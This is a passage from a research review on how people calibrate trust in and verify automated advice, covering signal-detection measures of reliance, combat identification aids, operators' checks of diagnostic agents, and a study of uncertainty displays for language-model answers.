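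Whether the fuller display improved *d′* in the second experiment depends on the analysis. Tatasciore and colleagues compared only the two fixed displays in a pooled analysis of six of the team's experiments, and the confidence interval for this experiment excluded zero. Across all six, the fuller display raised hit rates, *d′*, trust and the bias towards agreement, but not correct rejections. All six used much the same task, so the pooled result may not hold for other kinds of advice.

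Correct rejections are also harder to measure because only 10 of the 50 recommendations in a block are wrong. If participants reject about 70% of those, the average difference between two displays has a margin of error of about five percentage points from chance alone in a sample of 73. The gain in correct acceptances was only four points, so a single experiment of this size could miss a gain of the same size in correct rejections, though the pooled analysis makes a large gain unlikely. For an individual participant, accepting two wrong recommendations out of ten instead of one lowers *d′* by 0.44, which is more than the effect of the fuller display in 2024.

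The team decided not to compare people's decisions on missions where they chose the fuller display with their decisions on other missions, because people tended to choose it for difficult missions. A useful display could then look harmful, since people would make more mistakes on those missions. An experimenter could test whether the display helps by granting a random half of the requests for it, then comparing decisions where the request was granted with decisions where it was refused.

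### Detecting misplaced trust

A system could warn people when they seem to trust the agent too much or too little, instead of changing the display for everyone. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with unmanned vehicle missions. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. All participants used both a bare and a fuller display. The fuller display improved accuracy, decision times, workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of the fuller display.

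Such feedback requires a rule for judging trust while the task is going on. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed one that relies on behaviour, since stopping people to fill in questionnaires would be impractical. It compares the probability that the agent will succeed at a task ($P_{auto}$) with the probability that the person will succeed alone ($P_{man}$). It also uses the person's own estimates of these probabilities, $P_{trust}$ and $\hat{P}_{man}$. A person overtrusts the agent when

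$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} > P_{auto},$$

meaning that the person thinks the agent is better at the task when it is actually worse. Reversing both inequalities gives undertrust. Nobody has to report $P_{trust}$ or $\hat{P}_{man}$, because the rule assumes that people who hand over a task think the agent is better at it, and that people who keep the task think they are.

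In an online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to look for potholes at up to 30 checkpoints. At each one, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that people should be right more than 75% of the time, so choosing automatic inspection in bad weather counted as overtrusting the drone. Some participants received a cue if they had also done this at either of the previous two checkpoints. The cue could be, for example, a red warning triangle or a message that their choice might not be a good idea. People without cues kept using the automatic inspection, even though the screen always showed its current reliability. Cues changed people's choices, and one of the groups that received them had a significantly higher *d′*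 than the group without.

Okamura and Yamada's rule works in this task because people decide who should do the inspection before they see any answer. It would not work for decisions to accept or reject a recommended plan. In the 2024 experiment, participants were right on about 83% of practice missions without help, and the agent was right on 75%. Under the rule, the average participant would count as overtrusting the agent whenever they accepted its advice, even if they had checked it and found it correct.

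Other simple rules also have problems. A rule that compares agreement with reliability would not flag operator B, who can't tell good advice from bad. A rule that triggers a warning after each wrong acceptance would keep warning operator A, who judges advice reasonably well. A rule based on *d′* would need many missions to identify anyone reliably, and by then the warning might be too late. Some researchers avoid judging trust altogether. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes Pred-RC, a method for deciding whether to show confidence information by predicting how it will affect the probability that the person relies on the machine.

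The null result in the feedback study is weak evidence against any particular criterion for inappropriate trust. The criterion may have picked out the wrong people or the wrong moments, or it may have picked out the right ones and the participants checked the display but still missed the error. The pilots of the simulated drone could simply stop using the automatic inspection, but a participant told to check a plan carefully still has to notice the error, for example that the agent left out the effect of rain.

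An experimenter could separate these explanations by sending another group the same number of warnings at random times. If warnings triggered by the criterion led to more correct rejections over the next few missions than random warnings did, the criterion's timing would be helping. If both kinds made people slower but no more accurate, the problem would more likely be the instruction to check carefully.

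## Reliance compared with the known reliability of a combat identification aid

An operator should somewhat favour advice from an agent that is usually right. Researchers who know how often the agent is right can calculate how strongly the operator should favour its advice and compare that with what the operator does. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this method in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* to study reliance on an aid meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side.

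### "Friend" and "unknown"

With such an aid, a soldier's weapon sends a coded query to the target. If a friendly soldier's transponder replies, the aid signals "friend"; otherwise it signals "unknown". Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* points out that enemies and neutrals don't carry these transponders, so the aid can never positively identify an enemy. An unknown target could also be a friend whose transponder has failed.

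In the simulation, 24 participants decided whether to shoot, sometimes with the aid and sometimes without it. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told only half the participants how reliable it was. The researchers also measured how much participants trusted the aid's feedback and how reliable they believed the aid was.

Wang and colleagues inferred reliance from differences in response bias (*c*) between conditions. Their *c* means something different from the *c* in studies of advice, because the signal is the target's identity rather than the correctness of a recommendation.

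| | Shooting task | Accepting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The target is an enemy | The recommendation is right |
| Hit | Shooting an enemy | Accepting a right recommendation |
| False alarm | Shooting a friend | Accepting a wrong recommendation |
| Negative *c* | Leaning towards shooting | Leaning towards accepting |
| Sign of reliance | *c* changes with the aid's signal | *c* itself |

A participant who is inclined to shoot has a negative *c* in the shooting task even when ignoring the aid. Reliance appears only as a change in *c*, when the participant becomes more willing to shoot after "unknown" or less willing after "friend".

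### Deriving the best criterion

Suppose a participant gets an impression *x* of a target. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that impression if the target is an enemy, divided by its probability if the target is a friend. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that any target is an enemy gives the odds that this one is. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the participant should shoot when those odds exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio at which to switch is

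$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{signal})}.$$

If shooting a friend is *U* times as bad as sparing an enemy, the participant should demand *U* times as much evidence, which multiplies the right-hand side by *U*.

To turn this into a value of *c*, put the average impressions of enemies and friends at *d′*/2 and −*d′*/2. For normal curves with the same spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at *x* is

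$$\tfrac12\left(x+\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)^2-\tfrac12\left(x-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)^2 = x\,d'.$$

The best cutoff is therefore *c*\* = ln *β*\*/*d′*. The better people can distinguish friends from enemies, the less bias they need, because their own impressions are more informative.

When the aid gives a signal, the same rule applies with updated probabilities. If half of 200 targets are enemies and the transponders fail on a quarter of friends, the aid signals "friend" for 75 targets and "unknown" for the other 125, of which 100 are enemies. An unknown target is then an enemy 80% of the time, and *β*\* falls from 1 without the aid to 25/100, or 0.25. A participant with a *d′* of 2 should move *c* from 0 to −0.69. If half the transponders failed, only 67% of unknown targets would be enemies, and *c* should move only to −0.35. Participants who rely on the aid appropriately should therefore be more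 willing to shoot at unknown targets when the transponders are more reliable.

That 80% depends on how common enemies are. If only 20 of the 200 targets were enemies, the same transponders would leave 65 targets unknown, 45 of them friends, and an unknown target would be an enemy only 31% of the time. A soldier who remembered the 80% from training would be far too ready to shoot. "Unknown" still divides *β*\* by four in both settings.

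In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculate the ratio of the observed change in ln *β* between an aid's two signals to the best possible change. The best possible change depends only on how often the aid gives each signal for each kind of target, not on the base rate or the payoffs. They read a ratio of 1 as the warranted level of trust, a lower ratio as too little trust and a higher one as too much. By Lee and See's distinction, though, the ratio measures reliance, because the observed change comes entirely from what people do.

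The ratio doesn't work for an aid whose "friend" signal is never wrong. Nobody should shoot after such a signal, so the best possible change is infinite. Comparing decisions after "unknown" with decisions made without the aid avoids this problem.

### Operator A should agree more often

The rule also applies to operator A, who accepted 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones from an agent that was right 80% of the time. For A, a right recommendation is the signal, so the ideal ratio is 20/80. With a *d′* of 1.53, the ideal *c* is ln(0.25)/1.53, or about −0.90, and A's actual *c* was −0.51.

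At the ideal setting, A would accept 95% of the right recommendations and 55% of the wrong ones. A would then agree with the agent 87% of the time and make about 85 correct decisions in 100 instead of 84. A researcher who compared agreement with reliability would call A perfectly calibrated at 80% agreement and overreliant at 87%, although A makes more correct decisions at 87%.

The gain is small because accuracy changes little near the ideal *c*. A large gap between actual and ideal *c* can therefore reduce the number of correct decisions very little, and a researcher who reports the gap should also report the size of that reduction.

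The rule also changes the interpretation of the 2024 vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The ideal values below are approximate because they assume that both kinds of error are equally serious and use the published average *d′*.

| | Agent's reliability | *d′* | Actual *c* | Ideal *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare display | 75% | 1.79 | −0.23 | −0.61 |
| Fuller display | 75% | 2.18 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
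| Somewhat confident | 60% | 1.87 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Highly confident | 90% | 1.80 | −0.53 | −1.22 |

By this standard, people had been too reluctant to agree with the bare display, and the fuller one brought them close to the ideal, although the researchers worried that it made people too inclined to agree. The ideal also changed because *d′* rose, so researchers should calculate it separately for each display.

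The shortfall in reliance is larger for advice labelled highly confident. Participants relied on this advice much too little, but relied about the right amount on advice labelled somewhat confident. They made correct decisions on about 88% of the highly confident missions, compared with the 90% they would have got by accepting every recommendation. The value of *c* is rough because each display had only five wrong recommendations labelled highly confident, but the comparison of correct decisions doesn't depend on it.

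### Telling people the reliability

People who use an aid badly may have misjudged its reliability, or they may know it but fail to act on it. Telling half of the participants the reliability helps to separate these explanations. In the shooting task, the participants who were told adjusted their response bias to the aid's reliability more appropriately than those who were not. The second group's poor adjustment therefore probably came partly from not knowing how reliable the aid was.

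In the questionnaire results, trust in the aid's feedback correlated with participants' beliefs about its reliability and with their reliance, but beliefs and reliance did not correlate with each other. Wang and colleagues had asked whether trust linked belief to reliance, and these correlations don't settle that question. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a weak link from belief to reliance.

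Experimenters who disclose an aid's reliability also have to specify which reliability they mean. In the example with 200 targets, "friend" is always right and "unknown" indicates an enemy 80% of the time. Anyone who treated every unknown target as an enemy would be right on 87.5% of all targets. A participant who was told only the 87.5% figure and applied it to unknown targets would set *β* at 0.14 instead of 0.25, and would shoot too readily while trying to follow the instructions.

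People who are told how reliable an aid is can still form a different estimate after using it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants were told that the automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. After using the system, those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. An experimenter who discloses reliability should therefore still ask participants how reliable they believe the automation is.

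Knowing about an aid's weakness may not help people who lack the information to work around it. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), an aid that tracked friendly positions with a ten-second delay hurt performance whether or not participants knew about the delay. Those who knew could in principle allow for it, but they still couldn't see the friendly soldiers' current positions.

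### Errors with different costs

The equal-cost rule treats killing a friend as no worse than failing to shoot an enemy. Few soldiers would accept that, and the right ratio may change from one encounter to the next. Suppose a participant considers shooting a friend four times as bad. After "unknown" in the example, the best *β* is 4 × 0.25, or 1, so the participant should show no bias. Someone who compared this with the equal-cost ideal of 0.25 would wrongly conclude that the participant distrusted the aid. The participant's best *β* without the aid would have been 4, so the aid has reduced it by the full factor of four that its reliability justifies.

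The verdict on operator A has the same problem, because an experiment can't show that A's bias is wrong unless it sets the penalty for each kind of error. A's actual *c* would be ideal if the penalty for a wrong acceptance were about 1.8 times that for a wrong rejection, a modest difference for most military decisions. With the nine-to-one penalty that Strickland and colleagues used in their aircraft study, A's ideal *c* would be +0.53, and A would be far too ready to accept.

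Measuring the change between signals removes this difficulty only if the consequences of shooting or holding fire are the same after each signal, and in combat they might not be. A soldier who kills someone the aid had just identified as a friend would presumably face harsher questions than one who shot an unknown target. Soldiers would then have good reason to be especially careful after a "friend" signal, and that caution would look like overreliance on the aid.

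Participants in simulations may also weigh errors differently from soldiers. In the comparison of the two identification aids, participants were strongly biased towards engaging targets. But in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), participants became much more reluctant to shoot when friends carried uncertain identifying cues, and only slightly more willing to shoot when enemies did. This asymmetry could come from greater concern about friendly fire, or simply from a difference in how people interpret the two cues.

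### Learning from a few cases

A participant who isn't told the reliability has to estimate it from experience, and can do so only after finding out who the targets were. Even a perfect learner would often misestimate it. If 80% of unknown targets are enemies, there is about a 21% chance that at least 18 of the first 20 will be enemies, and a 9% chance that no more than 13 will be. The first sequence suggests a *β* of 0.11 or lower and the second a *β* of 0.54 or higher, although the aid is the same. Comparing either participant with the ideal for the true reliability would show a bias, even though both had made sensible inferences from what they saw.

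Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice was right and estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The estimates also depended heavily on the most recent outcomes.

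Researchers can use estimates like these to calculate two ideal levels of reliance, one based on the agent's true reliability and one based on what the participant believed it to be at the time. A participant who meets only the second ideal has acted correctly on a mistaken belief. Meeting neither suggests that the participant had trouble acting on their belief, assuming the researcher knows how serious each type of error is.

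### Too little adjustment, with or without an aid

People often adjust their criterion less than they should even when they work without an aid. Meyer and Kuchar cite studies of laboratory judgements, industrial inspection, dental images and military target detection in which people responded too weakly to base rates and payoffs. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". A participant who shifts their criterion only half as far as an aid warrants may therefore not distrust the aid.

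An experimenter could test this by adding a condition with the same probabilities but no aid. For example, participants could learn that 80% of the targets in one block are enemies, then work in another block with an aid whose "unknown" signal indicates an enemy 80% of the time. If they adjust equally little in both cases, the shortfall comes from how they use probabilities in general. Only an additional shortfall with the aid would be evidence about reliance on automation.

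Sluggishness doesn't fully explain how people rely on aids. In the production tasks that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. They relied too much on useless aids and too little on good ones, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms.

### Benchmarks for people working with an aid

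The ideal criterion also yields an ideal level of performance. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with this ideal and with several simpler strategies. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether random patterns of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, working alone on some trials and with an aid on others. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they found out after each judgement whether they had been correct.

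The aid raised participants' *d′* by 0.54 on average. The table gives the *d′* each strategy would have produced, relative to the *d′* participants achieved.

| Strategy | Difference from actual *d′* |
|---|---|
| Settle disagreements with the aid by tossing a coin | −0.27 |
| Defer to the aid at random on 93% of trials | +0.11 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is better, person or aid | +0.29 |
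| Answer "blue" only if person and aid both say blue | +0.46 |
| Use the best criterion after each of the aid's answers | +0.69 |
| Average the person's and the aid's evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Average the evidence with the best weights | +1.00 |

Participants did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid would have done alone. Their average hit rates were about 90% and their false alarm rates 8 to 10%, so they were right 90 to 91% of the time. Copying the aid every time would have given 93%. Comparing only aided and unaided performance would have made the aid look successful without revealing this loss.

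People can use the last two strategies only if they know how strong the aid's evidence is. The aid gave this strength as a number in two of the experiments, but people performed no better than in the experiment without the number. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, a later study by Bartlett and McCarley, tested whether changing the format of the aid's cues would help and found that it had no effect on how much people depended on the aid.

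Disclosing an aid's reliability can improve reliance without making it optimal. Participants' *c* averaged −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 after it answered "blue", whereas the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. Participants knew the aid's reliability but shifted *c* only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley note that Wang and colleagues had also found shifts smaller than the ideal.

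Either of two habits could increase people's agreement with the aid and so shift *c*. They might demand less evidence for the answer the aid favours, or they might judge each pattern as if they had no aid and then, on some disagreements, simply adopt its answer. Bartlett and McCarley fitted a model of each habit, and the two fitted almost equally well. They preferred the first explanation because the second required people's rates of deference to be spread evenly between never and always deferring, which they thought implausible.

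When the aid is wrong, someone who has only lowered the criterion will still overrule the aid if the contrary evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random will accept an obvious error as readily as a subtle one. Bartlett and McCarley suggest varying the strength of the evidence to tell these two habits apart. In a transparency experiment, that would mean including both blatant and subtle mistakes in the agent's plans.

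Other studies have found similar inefficiency in more realistic tasks. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), for example, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), people came close to the ideal with an aid barely better than chance, but fell far short of it with a highly reliable one. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, likewise found the largest shortfall when the aid was most reliable, and when the task was hardest.

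Efficiency can drop even when reliance and accuracy both rise, so these results don't mean that people rely less on better aids. With equal base rates and costs, and an aid that errs equally in both directions, ln *β* should move from neutral by about 0.4 for an aid that is right 60% of the time and by 2.6 for one that is right 93% of the time. Someone who relies more on the better aid, but by much less than this difference requires, will be further from the ideal with it.

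These benchmarks are harder to apply to transparent agents because the calculations assume that the person and the aid make independent errors. That is plausible in the dot task, where the simulated aid got its evidence separately from the image. It is less plausible when an operator plans a mission by reading the agent's own predictions. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, for instance, the graphs on the fuller display repeated the agent's mistakes. When operator and agent are likely to make the same errors, combining their judgements helps less. A benchmark that ignores this would overstate the possible improvement and make operators look inefficient for not achieving it.

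## Verification of the agent's advice

An operator who judges a plan only by the agent's account of it is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Verification means checking the agent's output against the underlying data before acting on it. Depending on the task, an operator might open a raw sensor reading, request more information, or look at the camera feed in which the agent reported a target.

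Participants can request more information without verifying the agent's advice. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display mostly showed the agent's own reasoning, so participants who requested it verified the advice only if they then compared that reasoning with the map.

Recording whether operators verify the agent's advice can reveal overreliance even when the agent is right. Accepting a right recommendation counts as correct whether or not the operator checked other information. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an operator who accepts everything will be wrong on only five recommendations in every hundred, but the software can record whether the operator checked each of the hundred.

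### Comparing checks with what a diagnosis requires

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology built a simulation that makes checks easy to record. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked engineering students to supervise a space capsule's life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm came on and an agent named the cause. The student then sent a repair order for that fault or a different one. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and disappeared again after 10 seconds.

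A plain count of clicks would treat every reading as equally useful. The researchers instead worked out which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings and others three or four. The most complex required two readings and two test interventions in the system. The verification score is

$$v = \frac{\text{necessary steps taken before the repair order}}{\text{all necessary steps}},$$

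so a student who opened three of four necessary readings would score 0.75. Human factors researchers call this a normative approach because it compares behaviour with a standard. The Berlin group had introduced it in an earlier experiment, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

The choice of standard affected the results. Over three blocks of correct diagnoses, students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had apparently learned which readings they could skip, though a researcher could easily mistake the decline for growing complacency.

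Checks were less complete when they took more work. Students took 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Students whose agent would also carry out the repair once they approved the diagnosis tended to leave out the test interventions on the complex faults.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) gives the best evidence that participants' checks can reveal overreliance before the agent makes a mistake. The analysis covered 23 students, who opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings while the agent gave nine correct diagnoses. When it later gave a wrong one, 74% of the students followed it. Those students had opened only 49% of the relevant readings for the nine correct diagnoses, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error. The two groups' decisions alone would not have distinguished them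 before the wrong diagnosis.

The agent also sometimes failed to raise an alarm, and half of the students had experienced two such misses in training. In the test, these students opened about 19 readings a minute while the agent was silent, compared with 14 for the others, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. When the agent first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the others. This pattern is close to Meyer's distinction between reliance on a silent device and compliance with an active one. A single verification rate for the whole session would have mixed the two behaviors.

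### Complete checks that missed the error

Some people follow a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the information they need to disprove it. The Berlin researchers counted these cases in several experiments. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports one with 88 students. Manzey and colleagues report the same experiment as their second, so the table lists it once.

| | Students with an agent | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After incomplete checks | After complete checks |
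|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 80% of these | 20% of these |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 6 | 5 |

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the agent diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to check it. The readings were not especially hard to interpret, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an agent diagnosed the same fault correctly.

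Complete checks could still reduce errors despite the counts of 11 and 7, because when nearly everyone checks thoroughly, most errors can come from thorough checkers. Suppose that 90 of 100 people check everything and 20% of them go wrong, while the other 10 check only partly and 70% of them go wrong. Then 18 errors follow complete checks and 7 follow incomplete ones. In the actual experiment, though, students who followed the wrong diagnosis and students who rejected it did not differ reliably in their verification scores.

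Students who caught the agent's error spent longer on each reading than they had when its diagnoses were correct, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. Noticing the contradiction probably caused the extra time, rather than the other way around, because the two groups had spent equally long on each reading while the agent was right.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five who had checked everything and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not recall the readings correctly. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the agent, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis. Among the 77 students who rejected it, only four failed to recall all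 the necessary readings.

The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people go through the routine of checking without paying attention. Some students may instead have noticed the low flow but remembered it as normal because they had just accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal flow. With only five people, the experiment can't show which happened.

An early mistake by the agent made students more careful. In the longer sessions, students who saw it fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings from then on, versus 92.0% for the others, and they kept checking at this rate even as their trust ratings recovered. Decision time did not differ reliably between the groups, so measuring only decision time, which is at best an indirect sign of checking, would have missed the change. Across all sessions, 4.5% of students who had seen an early mistake followed the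 final wrong diagnosis, versus 20.4% of those who had not. This drop is large relative to the difference of about five percentage points in checking, so perhaps these students also read the data more attentively.

### When a check is worth making

A verification score measures how completely someone checked, but not whether the check was worth the effort. As an illustration, suppose that a check costs 1 point and always reveals an error, and that a wrong acceptance costs 10 points. An operator who would otherwise accept the agent's recommendation should check it when

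$$(1-p)\,L > k,$$

where *p* is the agent's reliability, *L* is the cost of a wrong acceptance and *k* is the cost of a check. At 80% reliability, a check saves 0.2 × 10, or 2 points on average, and is worth making. At 95% it saves only 0.5 points, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is 90%. An operator who always checks the less reliable agent and never checks the more reliable one is therefore acting sensibly with both, and a researcher who took the missing checks as proof of overtrust would be wrong.

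People who check the agent's advice but overlook errors in it gain less from each check. If a check reveals only half of the errors, it saves 1 point when the agent is 80% reliable and so only breaks even. The best remedy may then be to make checks easier to interpret rather than to require more of them.

A good display can also reduce the number of checks by showing where they are needed. Suppose that the agent with 80% reliability is right 95% of the time on half of its missions and 65% on the other half. An operator who can't tell these missions apart should check them all, losing 1 point per mission. If the display distinguishes them, the operator should check only the less reliable half, losing 1 point on each of those missions and an average of 0.5 points to undetected errors on each of the others. This halves the rate of verification and reduces the average loss from 1 point per mission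 to 0.75.

The Berlin experiments did not put checks and errors on a common scale like this. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the agent was right on 18 of 19 faults, or about 95%, so under the values in the illustration nobody should have checked its diagnoses. In a real space capsule, however, a wrong repair could be far worse than making ten checks. The researchers had explicitly told students to check each diagnosis, so an incomplete check went against the instructions, but without a common scale we can't tell whether it was also a bad decision.

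### Paying to verify advice about unmanned vehicles

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with advice from an agent that was sometimes wrong. They could verify the advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they used it. Some participants had a more transparent display than others, and financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others.

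When the risk was high, participants verified the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. The cost rule predicts the increase in verification, because higher stakes raise *L* while *p* and *k* stay the same. Participants had good reason to verify more of the agent's advice on these missions even if they trusted it just as much. A verification rate therefore can't substitute for a trust rating, even when the agent's reliability is constant.

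The extra checks may not have produced all of the extra correct rejections, because people who put more effort into risky decisions might have caught more errors even without the calculator. As with requests for the fuller display, an experimenter could test this by denying people the calculator on randomly chosen missions and measuring how many more wrong recommendations they accepted.

Participants with the more transparent display used a calculator less often to verify the advice, and they no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions compared with low-risk ones. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was no different. Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking and decision time as a benefit. That is reasonable if wrong acceptances did not increase, because participants then got equally good results while spending less money and time. The drop in calculator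 use does not show that they had stopped scrutinising the advice.

### Evidence that is already on the screen

A transparent display can make a check unnecessary by showing data that people would otherwise have to look up. For example, a participant might use a calculator to find out whether a boat can reach its target in time. If a new display shows the boat's travel time beside the deadline, the participant can compare the two directly, and the software will record one fewer check even though the participant has examined the same question. The log would be identical for a participant who saw a screen full of figures, assumed that the agent had been thorough, and accepted the plan without reading any of them.

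One way to tell them apart is to plant different kinds of error in the agent's advice. If some errors are visible on the main display and others only through the calculator, a participant who reads the display carefully should catch the ones shown there. Another way is to cover each part of the display until the participant clicks on it, as in the Berlin simulation. This produces a good record of what the participant viewed, but it adds work to every glance and so removes some of the convenience the transparent display was meant to provide.

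Eye tracking does not require participants to click. A camera estimates where they are looking, so researchers can count and time their glances at the source data. The recordings are not always complete, as in the first convoy experiment, and even a perfect recording would only show where someone looked. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight simulator study by Sarter and colleagues in which pilots looked at the flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode. A fixation is therefore no better than a click as proof that the person used the information. Asking people immediately afterwards what they saw, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, gives partial evidence of this, but it interrupts the task and warns participants that more questions may follow.

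### Checking a language model's answers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded how often people went outside an agent's display to check its advice. Each of the 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions using answers that the language model GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

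The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram that split the answer into reasoning steps, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words highlighted in darker or lighter red according to how uncertain the model had been when it produced them.

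The diagram of reasoning steps was the only version that reliably reduced outside checking:

| | No uncertainty shown | Uncertainty for each reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 3.96 |

Participants who saw the diagram checked less but did not agree with the model more, and they were less confident in their own answers. Among those who saw the highlighted words, agreement rose to 73.0%, with an increase of about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, but they did not check reliably less than the group without uncertainty information. A researcher would have needed to measure both agreement and verification to notice both possible problems. Accuracy did not differ reliably between any of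 the groups.

Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that the diagram led people to do less independent fact-checking and rely more on the model's own cues. This is a concern because the model supplied both the answer and the uncertainty scores, and the researchers note that such models are often overconfident even when wrong. Someone who checks an answer only against those scores may repeat the model's error, just as an operator who checks a plan only against the agent's graphs may repeat the agent's.

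But the diagram may also have helped people decide when to check. Those who saw it searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. Their search rate for wrong answers was about the same as the overall rate in the group without uncertainty information, so most of the reduction probably came on questions where a search was less necessary. In that group, the model's correctness made no reliable difference to how often people checked. Better-timed searches did not lead to better decisions, as both groups accepted about 52% of the wrong answers.

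Checking the agent's advice often failed to reveal errors, partly because the questions were hard and some links were broken or irrelevant. One participant described carefully verifying the answers through web searches and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

The study can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because each version also looked different and calculated uncertainty in its own way. An interactive diagram gives people more to explore than a single bar does. The groups did not differ reliably in how long they took, so people with the diagram may have examined it during the time others spent on links and searches.

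Logs can miss checks. In the group without uncertainty information, people reported using internet search on about half of the questions, but the software recorded a search on only 34.2%. Some may have searched in another browser window, which the software could not record, or counted opening a link as a search. Others may have exaggerated how much they checked. The rates may be higher than in everyday use because the screen displayed the links and search panel prominently, which Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge could have drawn attention to them.

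## Trust ratings over time as a robot makes mistakes

In the US Army's Autonomous Squad Member experiments, participants watched a simulated ground robot travel with an infantry squad and choose its own actions. They made no decisions about the robot, so there were no acceptances or checks for software to log, and the researchers depended on ratings to measure how much participants trusted it.

### Three surveys about one robot

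In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested three displays on 45 students, 15 per display. The students followed the robot's icon across a map in six scenarios and answered questions about its status and surroundings. The simplest display showed the current state of four resources, such as battery and communications. The second added coloured zones for hazards and advantages on the route, such as enemy shelling or smooth terrain. The third also showed the robot's prediction of the resources it would have left at the end and marked which zones were uncertain.

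Each student filled in three trust surveys. They completed two of them, an 11-item version of the Jian questionnaire and a scale by Schaefer, both before and after the task.

| | Status only | Status and zones | Projections and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Jian survey, before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Adapted Jian survey, after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Schaefer scale, before | 65.6 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
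| Schaefer scale, after | 65.3 | 79.0 | 73.0 |

On the adapted Jian survey, the change in trust differed between displays (*p* = .045), and trust rose only in the group with zones. But no two displays differed reliably after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Average ratings on the Schaefer scale followed a similar pattern, but the effect was far from significant (*p* = .68). Students completed the third survey only at the end. It asked about four functions of the system separately, much like the survey in the first IMPACT experiment, and the status-only group gave the lowest ratings for all four.

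The surveys may give different results because they measure different things. The adapted Jian survey measures trust in automation in general, with statements such as "I can trust automated systems", so its score would rise only if watching one robot changed a student's view of all automation. On the Schaefer scale, students estimate what percentage of the time this particular robot will function successfully, malfunction and so on.

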